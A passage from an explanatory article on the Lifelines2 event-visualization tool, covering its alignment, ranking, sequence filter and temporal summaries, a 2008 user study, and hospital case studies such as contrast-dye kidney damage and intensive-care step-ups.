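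Magallanes and colleagues tried the method on a year of visits to a rheumatology clinic in Sheffield, England. The 26,455 visits followed only 161 different sequences, which kept the display manageable, but the researchers warn that other data sets can contain hundreds or thousands of different sequences and would need further summarizing. The alignment showed that consultations lasted considerably longer when the visit did not include a height and weight check. It did not show why, but the clinic's staff explained that patients who skipped the check were there for day-case procedures, such as receiving drugs through a drip, and that the system recorded the whole procedure as a consultation.

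## Ranking, filtering and counting events around the alignment line

After aligning several thousand records, an analyst still has to decide which to read. Lifelines2 can list the records with the most events of interest first, filter records by a rule, and summarize the displayed data in a bar chart. The most detailed published example of these tools in use is a search for patients with kidney damage from the contrast dye used in some scans.

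### Ranking and filtering by count

Lifelines2 normally lists records in order of their IDs. *Ranking* reorders them by how many events of a chosen category they contain, highest first, and shows that number next to each ID. For the scan patients, an analyst might rank by high creatinine readings, a sign of weak kidney function. The ranking counts events across the whole record, so a patient with 12 high readings several years before the scan ranks above one with three in the week after it.

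The count filter selects records that have at least a given number of events in one category. After the 2008 experiment, Wang extended the filter so it can count only the events before the line, or only those after the line, when an alignment is active. The program highlights the matching records. The analyst can keep or remove them and save the result as a named group.

### The sequence filter

A *sequence filter* selects records by the order of their events. The analyst builds a pattern from a column of menus, using each menu to choose an event that must occur or one that must not. For example, "stroke, no chest pain, bypass surgery" finds patients who had a stroke and later had bypass surgery without reporting chest pain in between.

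This is a weaker condition than having no B at all. A patient with chest pain before the stroke still matches. So does a patient who had a stroke, chest pain, a second stroke and then surgery, because there was no chest pain between the second stroke and the surgery. To find patients who never had chest pain, the analyst must also add its absence at the beginning and end of the pattern.

A reviewer could use the same kind of pattern to find runs in which an agent edited a file and then submitted its work without running a test in between.

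The filter treats one event as coming before another only if its time stamp is earlier. This matters little in the creatinine data, where only 16 of 32,134 events share a time stamp with another event. In a data set about the drug heparin, 31,251 of 65,728 events do, so the filter can miss sequences that happened in the right order.

Analysts cannot use the sequence filter to set time limits, such as surgery within three days of the stroke. Earlier research had found that search forms with full control over timing often overwhelmed people, so the designers kept the filter simple. The filter also ignores the alignment. If an analyst aligns records on the third heart attack, "heart attack" in a pattern can still match the first. Wang suggested adding a menu option that would stand for the sentinel event.

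### How the program searches for a sequence

Wang, Deshpande and Shneiderman describe the filter's search method in *A Temporal Pattern Search Algorithm for Personal History Event Visualization*. Lifelines2 already keeps a sorted list of a patient's events for each category, and the algorithm searches these lists instead of reading a single list of all the events from the beginning. To find the next contrast scan after day 20, it does a *binary search* of the contrast list, in which it checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats. It can ignore categories that are not in the pattern. Separate lists also avoid the arbitrary order that a single list would impose on simultaneous events.

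When the pattern requires an event, the algorithm jumps to the first one after the current time. When the pattern forbids an event, the algorithm looks up the next forbidden event and the next required one. If the required event comes first, the search continues. Otherwise the algorithm *backtracks*, discarding its previous match and looking for a later one.

Suppose the pattern is "normal reading, no high reading, contrast, high reading". A hypothetical patient has a normal reading on day 10, a high reading on day 20, contrast on day 30, a normal reading on day 50, contrast on day 60 and a high reading on day 63.

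| Step | What the algorithm looks up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First normal reading | Day 10 |
| 2 | Next high reading and next contrast after day 10 | The high reading (day 20) comes before the contrast (day 30), so it backtracks |
| 3 | Next normal reading from day 20 onward | Day 50 |
| 4 | Next high reading and next contrast after day 50 | The contrast (day 60) comes before the high reading (day 63), so it continues |
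| 5 | Next high reading after day 60 | Day 63, so the record matches |

In step 3 the search resumes at day 20, the date of the forbidden event. If the patient had another ten normal readings between days 10 and 20, the algorithm would skip them because they would all fail for the same reason.

Backtracking can undo more than one match. The paper gives the example of searching for "A, no B, C, no D or E, F" in a record with the events A C E B C A C D C F. The first A and the first C fit, but an E comes before the F. The second C has a B between it and the first A, so the algorithm has to discard that A too. It eventually matches the second A, the last C and the F.

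In the worst case, the work Temporal Pattern Search does grows in proportion to *m*²*n* log *n*, where *m* is the number of items in the pattern and *n* is the number of events in the record. A standard alternative, the nondeterministic finite automaton, reads the events one by one and tracks every partial match. Its work grows only in proportion to *mn*, but it generally has to read every event. If a pattern has no absences, Temporal Pattern Search needs at most about *m* log₂ *n* comparisons, or about 45 for five items and 500 events.

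### Speed and data size

Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm on 5,000 random records of 500 events each. It was consistently faster than the automaton, and more than ten times faster for patterns without absences. It took nearly a second on patterns designed to be as hard as possible for it. Java's standard text-matching tool took about 52 minutes to search a single 500-event record for a five-item pattern that was not there.

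A stronger competitor, Shift-And, stores many partial matches as the bits of one number and updates them together. On the random data, it was faster than Temporal Pattern Search for patterns that included absences and had up to about 30 items. The two were closer in speed on hospital data, where the patterns the physicians wanted to find had three to five items on average.

| Data set | Records | Events | Temporal Pattern Search | Shift-And |
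|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heparin | 841 | 65,728 | 12 ms | 20 ms |
| Creatinine | 3,598 | 32,134 | 51 ms | 20 ms |
| BiPAP (breathing support) | 6,583 | 135,951 | 66 ms | 82 ms |
| Room transfers | 51,006 | 207,187 | 93 ms | 99 ms |

The researchers had to remove simultaneous events for this comparison because the other methods could not handle them. All of these searches take under a tenth of a second, which is fast enough for an analyst to try one pattern after another.

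The program also has to redraw the screen. Wang considered 160 milliseconds the longest a redraw could take if the program was to feel fluid. On the smallest of his hospital data sets, drawing took more than five times as long as aligning, ranking or filtering. On the largest, those operations took about twice as long as drawing, because they process every record, but the program draws details only for the records on screen.

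Wang tested Lifelines2 with up to 100,000 records and more than 1.5 million events, all held in memory. A hospital's live database may hold millions of patients, so he proposed, as future work, keeping the records in files on disk and loading only the necessary ones into memory. Searching for a sequence in the database was too slow, even with thousands of patients. He found it more effective to query the database for patients who had all the required events in any order, and then check the order in a tool such as Lifelines2.

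### Temporal summaries

The bars of a *temporal summary* share a time axis with the records above them. When an alignment is active, the first bar to the right of the alignment line might cover the first day after the sentinel event. The analyst can show up to three event categories, stacked in different colors.

The bars can count events, records with at least one such event, or events per record. Suppose four patients are on the screen. On the third day after contrast, one has three high readings, another has one, and the other two have none. The bar for that day has a height of four if it counts events, two if it counts records, and one if it counts events per record.

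Each bar covers one division of the time axis, so the bars change from days to months or years as the analyst zooms out. When the bars count events, a yearly bar is the sum of its 12 monthly bars. When they count records, the yearly bar can be smaller than that sum, because a patient with high readings in both January and February appears in two monthly bars but only once in the yearly bar.

The analyst can also draw a box on the chart to select every record with an event of the displayed category in the period the box covers. If the chart shows high readings, for example, a box over the first 14 days after the line selects patients who had one within two weeks of the sentinel event. The sequence filter can't set time limits like this.

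### Why high readings clustered around the scan

According to the University of Maryland's project page, 1% to 7% of people have reduced kidney function after receiving contrast dye. The reaction usually occurs within 14 days and can be fatal if unnoticed, so doctors test creatinine before and after the scan. Wang and colleagues looked for affected patients among 3,598 people who had received contrast. The team developed the example with physicians over six months, adding features as the physicians needed them, so it shows the tools on a problem they were built to solve.

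They aligned the records on each patient's first contrast scan, ranked them by number of high creatinine readings, and displayed those readings in a temporal summary. The high readings clustered around the alignment line. The patients' kidneys may have been working less well around the time of the scan, or doctors may have ordered more tests then.

To find out, the researchers added the normal and low readings to the chart. Tests of all kinds were more common near the line, so they concluded that the second explanation was more likely.

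Suppose 10% of creatinine tests come back high every week. If doctors order 100 tests in an ordinary week and 600 in the week of the scan, the number of high readings rises from 10 to 60. The bar is six times as tall even though the patients' kidney function hasn't changed. Normal readings also rise sixfold, from 90 to 540, but the analyst can see this only by displaying them.

Switching to events per record would not help, because it divides by the number of patients. With 1,000 patients, the average would still rise from 0.01 to 0.06 high readings per patient. Counting records has a similar problem, since a patient with more tests has more chances of at least one high result. The analyst needs the share of *tests* that were high, but none of the three counts gives it, and the stacked bars only allow an estimate by eye.

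The normal readings show that testing increased, but kidney function may also have changed. If the share of high results had risen from 10% to 15%, the stacked bars would have looked much the same at a glance. Doctors may also test the patients they are most worried about, so even the share of high results might not describe the whole group.

### From 3,598 patients to 84

Lifelines2 can split records into four groups, according to whether events of a chosen category occur only before the alignment line, only after it, on both sides or on neither. The University of Maryland's *lifelines2 tutorial* explains that only this category determines the groups, although their charts can show other categories too. In one example with 3,598 patients, 2,408 had no high creatinine readings and 564 had them both before and after they first received contrast.

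The physicians suspected that many of the 564 patients had chronic kidney problems that the contrast had not caused. At their suggestion, Wang and colleagues removed the 219 patients who had at least four high readings before their first dose of contrast. This rule also depends on how often doctors tested people. A patient with chronic disease who had only two tests before the scan would stay in, because two tests cannot produce four high readings.

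The researchers then aligned the remaining records on all contrasts and drew a box over the following two weeks. This selected 792 patients with a high reading within two weeks of *any* contrast. The physicians found that almost 90% of them did not fit the expected course of the reaction. The box required only a high reading after the contrast, not a normal creatinine level before it.

The physicians therefore asked for a normal reading first. The sequence filter now required a normal reading, then contrast with no high reading in between, and then a high reading, which left 157 patients. Finally, the researchers removed patients with only one or two high readings because they were unlikely cases.

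| Step | Patients left |
|---|---|
| Align on first contrast | 3,598 |
| Remove those with four or more high readings before it | 3,379 |
| Keep those with a high reading within two weeks after any contrast | 792 |
| Keep those with the sequence normal, no high, contrast, high | 157 |
| Remove those with two or fewer high readings | 84 |

The temporal summary of the 157 patients showed a peak in high readings on the third day after contrast. In all the earlier groups, the number of high readings had fallen steadily after the alignment line. Wang and colleagues took the peak as a sign that the search was going in the right direction. A routine retest on the third day could also produce a peak, and displaying the same patients' normal readings would help check this.

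Some of the final 84 could still be false matches, because different scans can satisfy the two-week window and the sequence filter. For example, a patient might have a normal reading and a contrast scan in January, a high reading in April, and two more high readings in June, one just before a second scan and one two days after it. The June scan satisfies the two-week window, while the events from January to April satisfy the sequence. With three high readings, the patient passes every step, yet neither scan was followed within two weeks by a change from normal to high.

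The physicians compared the 84 patients, 2.3% of the original 3,598, with published studies and found the number plausible for a large hospital. But 157 patients would be 4.4%, which is also within the project page's range of 1% to 7%, so the comparison is too imprecise to show that the last cut was right. Wang and colleagues describe the 84 only as *potential* cases.

### Comparing groups of different sizes

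Wang and colleagues also compared the 157 patients with the other 3,441. They used events per record because raw counts would be misleading for groups of such different sizes. If the 157 had five high readings each and the others had one each, the totals would be 785 and 3,441, and the larger group would have the taller bar despite having fewer high readings per patient.

On that measure, the 157 had much higher monthly averages. Wang and colleagues explain that these were higher-risk patients, so doctors tested them more often. Dividing by the number of patients had corrected for group size but not for the frequency of testing. The sequence filter also accounts for part of the difference, because it admitted only patients with at least one normal and one high reading, while most of the other 3,441 had no high readings.

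## The 2008 experiment on alignment

For their 2008 paper, Wang and colleagues wanted to measure how much alignment added to the other tools in Lifelines2. The version they tested could align, rank and filter records, but its sequence filter could not yet exclude an event. Because medical professionals have little time for experiments, the researchers recruited 20 graduate students, faculty and staff and gave them invented records of graduate school careers, with events such as class sign-ups, paper submissions, dissertation proposals, defenses and job applications. Medical experts confirmed that the experiment's questions resembled those a medical researcher would ask.

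Each participant answered every question twice, once with alignment and once without. Ranking and filtering were available both times, so participants still had useful tools without alignment. The two attempts used different data of similar difficulty, so nobody could reuse an answer. The researchers balanced the order of the two versions across participants so that practice would not favor either one.

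Wang paid each participant $10 and gave another $10 to the one with the most correct answers, using speed only to break ties, so participants had a reason to put accuracy first. After 15 minutes of training, they read each question and planned how to answer it before the researchers loaded the data and started the clock. The recorded times therefore exclude the time participants spent deciding which event to align on.

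### Four questions about graduate students

| Task | Question | Time with alignment | Errors with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many students submitted a paper in the month after their proposal? (5 records) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 2 | The same question (20 records) | 65% faster | Fewer and smaller |
| 3 | How many students published at least three papers between proposal and defense? | 2.9% faster, not significant | Possibly fewer |
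| 4 | Which event was most common within a month of a student's first paper? | 62% faster | No significant difference |

In Task 1, all five records fit on the screen, and participants could count the answer without zooming or scrolling. Wang and colleagues had expected alignment to save some time even here. The averages were slightly better with alignment, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

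Task 2 had 20 records spread over a longer period. With the proposals aligned, participants could zoom in once and count the rows with a paper in the month after the proposal. Without alignment, they had to zoom in on each student's proposal separately. Participants were much faster with alignment (p < 0.0001). They also made fewer mistakes, and their wrong answers were closer to the right ones.

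The contrast between Tasks 1 and 2 supports the argument that alignment saves time by reducing zooming and scrolling. One participant said scrolling had been "a big distraction". The experiment can't separate the effect of more records from that of a longer period, because Task 2 changed both. The participants also worked on a 14-inch laptop. The unaligned version would have needed less scrolling on a larger monitor, so the gain from alignment might have been smaller.

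Task 3 concerns the time between two events, but alignment lines up only one of them. More than two-thirds of the participants aligned on the proposal and added a filter, usually for at least three papers or for the sequence "proposal, paper, defense". According to Wang and colleagues, aligning on the defense was most effective. It removes from the screen every student who has not defended, and those students cannot count toward the answer. If 20 students had proposed and eight of them had defended, aligning on the defense would leave eight rows to inspect, compared with 20 when aligning on the proposal.

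No participant aligned on the defense. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people need time to learn to use a new feature well, even with data from a familiar setting. The mistake may have made little difference to some participants, since the "proposal, paper, defense" filter also removes students who never defended. Because no one tried the better anchor, the experiment does not show how much time it would have saved.

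Participants tended to make fewer errors with alignment in Task 3, but the evidence is weak (p < 0.1). The researchers had set their significance threshold at 0.05.

Task 4 was the most exploratory of the four, because participants did not know in advance which event they were looking for. All but one used alignment when it was available, and the gain in speed was nearly as large as in Task 2. When they could not align the records, most filtered for paper submissions, while seven used neither filtering nor ranking and searched by eye. Ranking was unpopular throughout the experiment. Participants usually narrowed the data with a filter, aligned it if possible, and then inspected the remaining records.

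The summaries of these results do not quite agree. The paper's abstract gives a 61% speed improvement for complex tasks and its conclusion gives "up to 60%", although the gains reported for Tasks 2 and 4 are 65% and 62%. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference or say exactly what "65% faster" means. A question that takes 100 seconds without alignment would take 35 seconds if alignment cut the time by 65%, but about 61 seconds if it increased the speed by 65%. Either would save substantial time for someone who asks dozens of such questions in a day.

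On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated alignment's helpfulness in these tasks at 8.3 on average and their agreement that it made them faster at 7.95. One man noticed that he was lining up the records in his head when the feature was missing.

### Known anchors and clean records

Tasks 1, 2 and 4 name the sentinel event in the question. For example, a question about papers submitted in the month after a proposal tells the participant to choose "proposal" from the menu. The researchers deliberately made the choice clear in the first two tasks. An analyst starting an investigation may have to try several sentinel events before finding a useful one. The experiment did not time that search, so the large gains in speed apply to an analyst who already has a good sentinel event. Task 3 is the experiment's only evidence on how well people choose a sentinel event when the best choice is not obvious,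 and participants chose poorly in that task.

All four questions also have definite answers that a programmer could have computed with a query. The researchers needed such answers to count errors, but Lifelines2 is most useful when an analyst does not yet know what to ask. Even Task 4 specified the anchor and the one-month window. No task asked why something had happened, such as why a student never reached a defense. That kind of question would be closer to what a reviewer wants to know about a failed agent run.

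The records were also cleaner than hospital data. Wang and colleagues note that an emergency physician, a cardiologist and a billing clerk may each record the same heart attack, so that it appears three times in three days. An analyst who aligned that record on the second heart attack would be using a duplicate entry for the first. A dissertation proposal is a much more reliable anchor because a student normally has only one.

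The experiment had 20 participants, a small sample but not an unusual one for this kind of research. Wang and colleagues presented it at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. In *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, Caine (2016) examined all the papers from the 2014 conference and found that the most common sample size was 12. Caine also argues that there is no fixed number below which a sample is too small, because each additional participant adds some information.

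All 20 participants worked both with and without alignment, so the comparison does not depend on whether one group had faster workers. The speed differences in Tasks 2 and 4 are very unlikely to be due to chance. The exact percentages are less certain because they come from a few questions and a few data sets, and a sample of this size could easily miss a modest benefit in Tasks 1 and 3.

A later experiment did not find the same advantage. Zhang, whose tests of two-event alignment appear above, also asked participants about blood glucose shortly before or after a meal, such as how many days had only high readings in the two hours before lunch. Aligning the days on one meal made no significant difference to accuracy. With three days on the screen, it slowed participants, who took 45 seconds compared with 31 seconds for those without alignment (p = 0.02), but with 14 days it made no significant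 difference to speed.

Zhang notes that this seems to contradict the Lifelines2 result and suggests that the displays may explain it. Zhang's participants read a glucose curve with meals drawn on top, which is more cluttered than rows of triangles. The time scales probably matter too. Each of Zhang's rows covered 24 hours, and people tend to eat lunch at about the same time each day, so the lunches were roughly lined up before any alignment. The dissertation proposals in Task 2 were scattered over a much longer period. Together, the two experiments suggest that alignment helps most when the sentinel events are far apart on the original time axis and the analyst would otherwise have to search for them.

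### Four medical professionals

Wang and colleagues also showed Lifelines2 to a nurse, a physician and two nursing school faculty members, none of whom had helped develop it. They explored real patient records that the hospital had de-identified, talking aloud as they worked. These sessions could reveal misunderstandings and suggest improvements, but with only four participants and no comparison group, they could not show that the program made anyone faster or more accurate.

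Three of the four participants understood the display immediately. The other first thought that each triangle stood for a set of patients, but soon corrected herself. After a demonstration of the tools, all four quickly aligned or filtered a set of asthma and pneumonia patients to look for an overall pattern. They liked being able to zoom in once on the first pneumonia and then scroll down. One suggested grouping patients by whether another event came before or after the sentinel event, which later versions of Lifelines2 can do.

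The researchers then gave the four participants records of 45 patients with heart problems, this time with little guidance, and asked which event most often occurred together with a heart attack. Although the question named the event to align on, as in Tasks 2 and 4, only two people in this very small group quickly aligned the records on the heart attack. They saw that the answer was coronary atherosclerosis, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart.

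Using Lifelines2 also led the professionals to explain what they saw. One noticed a patient who had pneumonia every autumn, often with asthma. She guessed that the patient was elderly and caught pneumonia each flu season. One year the record showed a steroid prescription and no asthma afterward, and she concluded that a doctor had probably prescribed the steroid as a precaution.

Her explanation is plausible, and it shows that a knowledgeable reader can infer a lot from a few triangles. But the record did not include the reason for the prescription, and a single year without asthma could have been chance. She also needed calendar dates to see that the pneumonia returned in autumn, which relative time would not have shown.

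### Intervals of validity

Steroids caused a different problem in the hospital data. Doctors prescribe them for asthma, rheumatoid arthritis and other long-lasting conditions, and the data does not include the reason for each prescription. Suppose a patient is diagnosed with rheumatism in January and asthma in June, then prescribed steroids a few days later. On the screen, the steroids appear next to the asthma, and the rheumatism looks like an event from five months earlier. The researchers' colleagues at Harvard reported that even highly trained professionals misread the display this way, although they know that rheumatism lasts for years.

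An *interval of validity* is a line drawn around a point event to show how long the condition it reports probably lasted. For each event category, the user sets how far the line extends before and after the event, in units from hours to months, or as infinity. Every asthma diagnosis might get a line that starts four days before it, because the patient was probably ill before seeing a doctor, and ends two weeks after it. A rheumatism diagnosis can have a line that never ends, which would reach the steroid prescription in June. The lengths are estimates for a whole category, so a mild case of asthma gets the same line as a severe one. Wang and colleagues set them by hand from physicians' suggestions, and expected that a trusted data provider would eventually supply them or a program would calculate them from facts such as the patient's age.

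The same 20 participants answered two more questions about graduate students, this time to test the lines. Alignment was available throughout, and everyone used it. In Task 5, participants had to say how many students had made their proposal while taking a class, assuming that a class lasts three months. In Task 6, they also had to assume that students spend two months preparing a proposal, and say how many had been preparing one while taking a class.

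The researchers expected the lines to make both tasks faster and more accurate, especially Task 6. In that task, the lines let someone check for overlaps instead of having to extend each class forward by three months and each proposal back by two.

The lines did not significantly affect speed in either task. In Task 6, participants were less likely to make a mistake with the lines, by a margin of 30%, though again the evidence was weak (p < 0.1). In Task 5, they were more likely to make a mistake with the lines (p < 0.05), and their errors were larger.

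One participant's explanation for Task 5 was that she trusted the lines when she could see them and was less inclined to zoom in and check. If the screen shows four years across 1,000 pixels, a proposal three days after the end of a class is only two pixels past the end of the line, so it is easy to count by mistake.

This may be right, but the Task 5 result could also be a fluke. Across the six tasks, the researchers made 17 comparisons of time, error rate and error size. With a threshold of 0.05, about one of these would appear significant by chance even if neither feature had any effect. The gains in speed from alignment are much less likely to be due to chance, because their p-values were far smaller.

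Participants still rated the lines 7.85 out of 9 for helpfulness and 7.55 for making them faster, though the timings did not confirm a speedup. Both questions stated the durations, so neither tested the lines' main purpose, which was to remind people of durations they might forget.

The researchers showed medical professionals the records of 11 asthma patients who had received steroids, and asked them to choose patients for a study of people who took steroids *for asthma*. Most looked for the event just before each prescription and chose the patient if that event was a recent asthma diagnosis. None paid much attention to the possibility that the prescription was for long-lasting rheumatism. The professionals then repeated the exercise with lines that lasted two weeks after pneumonia, four months after asthma and indefinitely after rheumatoid arthritis.

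The lines changed some of the professionals' answers. Wang and colleagues expected them to choose fewer patients once they noticed the arthritis, but two chose more. Some prescriptions had seemed unrelated to asthma because the last diagnosis was three months earlier, and the four-month line now reached them. A physician had suggested four months, and a two-month line would have ended before those prescriptions.

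Two of the four also took the lines as known durations, though they were only estimates. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021) calls this kind of misreading a *deterministic construal error* and describes it in weather forecasts. In one experiment, a bracket showed the range that had an 80% chance of containing a temperature. Although a key explained this, 36% of participants thought the ends of the bracket were the day's high and the night's low. Dashed lines and blurred ends did not help. When the researchers replaced the bracket with text, 94% correctly identified the forecast high and low. In another study, even professional forecasters misread a map of the *probability* of rain, with a third taking the stronger colors to mean *more* rain.

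Wang and colleagues called for better ways to draw uncertain durations. In *Visual Encodings of Temporal Uncertainty*, Gschwandtner, Bögl and colleagues tested six designs for intervals with an uncertain start and end on 72 computer science students. For judging durations and the earliest and latest possible times, they recommend error bars or a lighter shade for the uncertain parts. But they explained the types of uncertainty to the students first, so their results do not show whether an unprepared doctor would realize that a pale section is an estimate. The weather experiments suggest that a few words next to the line, such as "estimated, about four months", might work better than a change in its appearance.

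Two of the professionals disliked having someone else set the lengths, because they might not trust that person's judgment, but they had no objection to setting the lengths themselves to suit their own questions. After these mixed results, Wang moved the controls for intervals of validity deeper into the program to make room for more important features. He demonstrated the lines to the physicians and hospital administrators in his later case studies, but none of them mentioned the feature.

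## Lifelines2 in use at hospitals

In the 2008 experiment, the researchers wrote the questions and created the data themselves. To see how Lifelines2 worked for people with their own questions, the Maryland group did eleven case studies over two and a half years. Eight were medical, mainly with physicians at Washington Hospital Center. The other three concerned the progress of graduate students, phone calls within a drug trafficking ring, and how visitors read books in an online children's library.

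### How the case studies worked

The group used a method that two of Lifelines2's designers, Shneiderman and Plaisant, had proposed for evaluating visualization tools. Analysts work on a real problem with their own data for weeks or months, while the researchers collect observations, interviews and software logs and judge the tool by whether the analysts succeed.

Wang divides the studies into two phases. In the early studies, which included the search for kidney damage after contrast scans, he added major features as the physicians asked for them. In the later studies, he only fixed bugs and made small changes.

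The physicians usually told Wang what to do while he worked the controls. After a ten-minute demonstration, they could give instructions in the program's own terms, such as which event to align on and which category to rank by. They understood what the operations did, but this doesn't show that they could have found the right menus by themselves. Phuong Ho, a physician who operated the program alone, had no trouble with alignment, ranking or the temporal summaries. He had difficulty turning his question into a sequence filter, partly because the filter's controls were not visible on the main screen.

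Two of the early studies stalled. In one, physicians wanted to find patients whose platelets had dropped after they received heparin, but they could meet only about once every two months. After four months of preparation, they explored the data and realized that too many other things could have caused the drop. The other study looked at injured patients whose hematocrit, the proportion of red cells in the blood, fell by more than 25% within a day of admission. Lifelines2 could show that a reading was "low" but not how far it had fallen, and even a small drop can move a reading from "normal" to "low". The physicians were uncomfortable judging the results without the numbers.

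None of the studies had a second group of analysts answer the same question with a different tool. Lifelines2's developers also helped prepare the data, operated the program and reported the results. The studies are therefore good evidence of what physicians wanted to do with aligned records, but weak evidence that Lifelines2 was better than the alternatives.

### Patients who moved to intensive care within a day

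Ho's study was the most complete example of hospital use. Washington Hospital Center had intensive care rooms for the sickest patients, intermediate care rooms for patients who needed extra attention, and ordinary wards. Nurses had complained that more and more patients needed intensive care soon after going to intermediate care. The hospital called these cases "step-ups". They could mean that staff were making mistakes in *triage*, the initial decision about how much care a patient needs.

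The hospital already had several ways to count such cases, but Ho trusted none of them. An automatic quarterly report missed patients who had entered the hospital before the quarter began. Physicians could run a broader database search and process the results in Excel, but the scripts took half a working day to write and missed many cases. Reading the records by hand was more reliable, but took five to ten minutes per patient, or roughly 40 to 80 hours for the 500 patients in a busy quarter.

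Ho and Wang first planned to align the records on entry to intermediate care and select every patient who entered intensive care within the next 24 hours. When they looked at the records together, Ho noticed two kinds of patients who did not belong. Some had gone from intermediate care to an ordinary ward before intensive care, so the original triage decision was not to blame. Others had been in intensive care before they entered intermediate care. Their return might mean that they had left intensive care too soon, which was a different problem.

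Four invented patients show the rules that resulted. Times are in hours after entry to intermediate care.

| Patient | Other room transfers | Step-up? |
|---|---|---|
| P | Intensive care at +10 | Yes |
| Q | Intensive care at −30 and +10 | No, already in intensive care before |
| R | Ordinary ward at +6, intensive care at +20 | No, on a ward in between |
| S | Intensive care at +40 | No, more than 24 hours later |

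The final procedure had six steps:

1. Use the sequence filter to keep patients with the pattern "intermediate care, no ordinary ward, intensive care", and save them as a group.
2. Align their records on the first entry to intermediate care.
3. Draw a box over the whole period before the alignment line, and remove patients who entered intensive care during it.
4. Draw a box over the first 24 hours after the line, and keep patients who entered intensive care during it.
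5. Save and export the result.
6. Return to the group from step 1 and repeat the procedure for the second entry to intermediate care, then the third, until no patient has that many.

The procedure can miscount patients because the sequence filter ignores the alignment. Suppose patient R returns to intermediate care on day 10 and goes straight to intensive care on day 12. This later move satisfies the filter in step 1, while the original move at +20 hours satisfies the 24-hour window in step 4. The program would count R as a step-up, although neither move qualifies. Such patients are probably rare, and Ho could catch them by looking through the selected records, as he liked to do.

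Ho and Wang repeated the analysis for all twelve quarters from 2007 to 2009. The number of step-ups had risen, as the nurses thought, but so had the number of patients in intermediate care. The share who moved to intensive care within a day mostly stayed between 4% and 7%, according to figures the group published in 2011. If 5% of patients are step-ups, a unit that grows from 200 patients to 400 will go from 10 step-ups to 20, even if triage has not changed. Ho attributed the increase in patients to the hospital's expansion of intermediate care, not to more illness or injury.

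He presented the results at a meeting of the hospital's physicians. They considered the rates acceptable and decided that triage probably did not need to change. They also wanted to repeat the analysis every quarter to compare later results with a historical baseline.

The decision was reasonable, since the complaint was about an increase and the rate had not clearly increased. But the numbers are too small to rule out a modest change. In a quarter with 15 step-ups among 300 patients (5%), chance alone could easily make the number 11 or 19, which would put the rate below 4% or above 6%. A stable rate also does not show that triage was good. Some patients get worse in ways nobody could have predicted, and a hospital could lower its rate by sending more borderline patients to intensive care from the start.

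Ho also wondered whether the rate rose in the third quarter, when new, less experienced physicians arrived. They might miss signs that a patient was seriously ill, or be overcautious and send too many patients to intensive care. Wang found no peak in the third quarter, and Ho credited the senior physicians who reviewed the newcomers' decisions. The two kinds of mistake would also push the rate in opposite directions, so the rate could stay flat even if physicians made both.

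### Choosing the middle event

In a related study, Ho looked for patients who left a higher level of care and soon had to return, which the hospital called a "bounce-back". A typical sequence was intensive care, ordinary ward, intensive care. He looked for five such sequences, all with a return within 48 hours of the patient entering the lower level of care.

Each sequence had three events, so the choice of which to align on was less obvious. Ho and Wang chose the middle one. The 48-hour limit started at that event, so they could apply it by drawing a single box to the right of the alignment line. If they had aligned on the first event, the limit would have started at a different place in every row, because patients could stay at the higher level for any length of time.

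Wang reports that 19 (3.3%) of the 576 patients admitted to intermediate or intensive care between July and September 2009 had bounced back. This was within the range the hospital expected. Looking through the records, Ho could also see patients who had missed the 48-hour limit by a minute or two and decide whether to include them. A database query would have excluded them without showing how close they were.

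The work was still clumsy because Lifelines2 could not combine groups. The two men had to export a file for each pattern and merge the files in a text editor. Ho most wanted the program to record the procedure and repeat it every quarter, while letting him inspect and correct the results.

He said that Lifelines2 let him find the patterns in minutes and that he trusted the results much more than those from Excel. His comparison is informative because he had used both methods on the same kind of question. But nobody timed the two methods or checked both sets of results against a full manual review, and the minutes he reported did not include the time spent working out the procedure with Wang or preparing the data.

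### Hospital stays after a positive heparin test

The heparin project resumed with a physician who had more time, Vikramjit Mukherjee, and a narrower question. The physicians wanted to know whether intensive care patients who had a reaction to heparin stayed in the hospital longer. The reaction is a dangerous drop in platelets that heparin sometimes causes, usually five to nine days after the first dose. Doctors check for it with an antibody test. A negative result is about 98% reliable, but only about a quarter of the patients who test positive have the reaction.

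Wang and colleagues started with 841 patients who had taken the test in 2008. Of these, 450 had been in intensive care and received heparin; 93 of them tested positive and 357 did not. The team aligned the records on each patient's first admission to intensive care and used events per record to compare when the two groups left the hospital. More than 80% of the 357 left within a month, while the 93 tended to stay longer.

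The team then selected patients who were more likely to have had the reaction. A sequence filter found 63 whose platelets were normal before heparin and low afterward, and who then tested positive. Of these, 20 had tested positive five to nine days after their first dose. The physicians expected longer stays in each narrower group. Stays did seem to lengthen until the last group, which had an unusually large share of deaths in the first month. A death ends a hospital stay, so a few deaths among 20 patients can change the whole chart.

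The difference between the groups of 93 and 357 is more reliable, but it does not show that the reaction caused the longer stays. If a quarter of the positive results were correct, only about 23 of the 93 patients had the reaction. The others might have stayed longer because they were already sicker, or because the hospital treated everyone who tested positive as if they had the reaction.

A second comparison also suggests that the hospital treated these patients alike. Patients who tested positive had far more platelet tests than those who tested negative, but the number of tests differed little among the groups of 93, 63 and 20 patients. The physicians had expected more tests in the narrower groups. Wang and colleagues concluded that the number of tests reflected how the hospital responded to a positive result, not how likely the patient was to have the reaction.

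Mukherjee had previously organized such records in Excel and reviewed each one by hand. He still expected to review the most likely cases manually, but thought using Lifelines2 to select them could save him tens of hours.

### An alignment event outside the patient's history

Another study used the spring clock change, which happened to everyone on the same day, as the sentinel event. Research in Sweden had found more heart attacks in the week after clocks went forward. Mark Smith, a physician at Washington Hospital Center, wanted to know whether his hospital's data showed the same pattern. Wang added the clock changes from 2004 to 2008 to the patients' records and aligned the records on every spring change.

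Alignment laid the five springs on top of one another, so the temporal summary could count the heart attacks on each day before and after the change across all five years. Comparing patients within one year did not require alignment, because they already shared the same calendar.

The chart showed a rise after the spring change, but it looked no different from the chart's other rises. Wang copied the daily counts into Excel and compared them using the Swedish study's method. He found about 22% more heart attacks in the week after the spring change than in the week after the autumn one. Unlike the Swedish researchers, he found no decrease after the autumn change. The Swedish study had about a hundred times as much data, so the hospital's result adds little to the medical evidence. But the whole analysis took two hours, including converting the data, which shows that Lifelines2 could be a fast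 way to count events around a date.

### What analysts did in 426 sessions

From September 2008, Lifelines2 recorded the commands people used. Wang discarded very short sessions and those that looked like software testing, which left 426 of the 2,477 logs. They covered the hospital studies, but not the drug trafficking or student studies, whose data was confidential.

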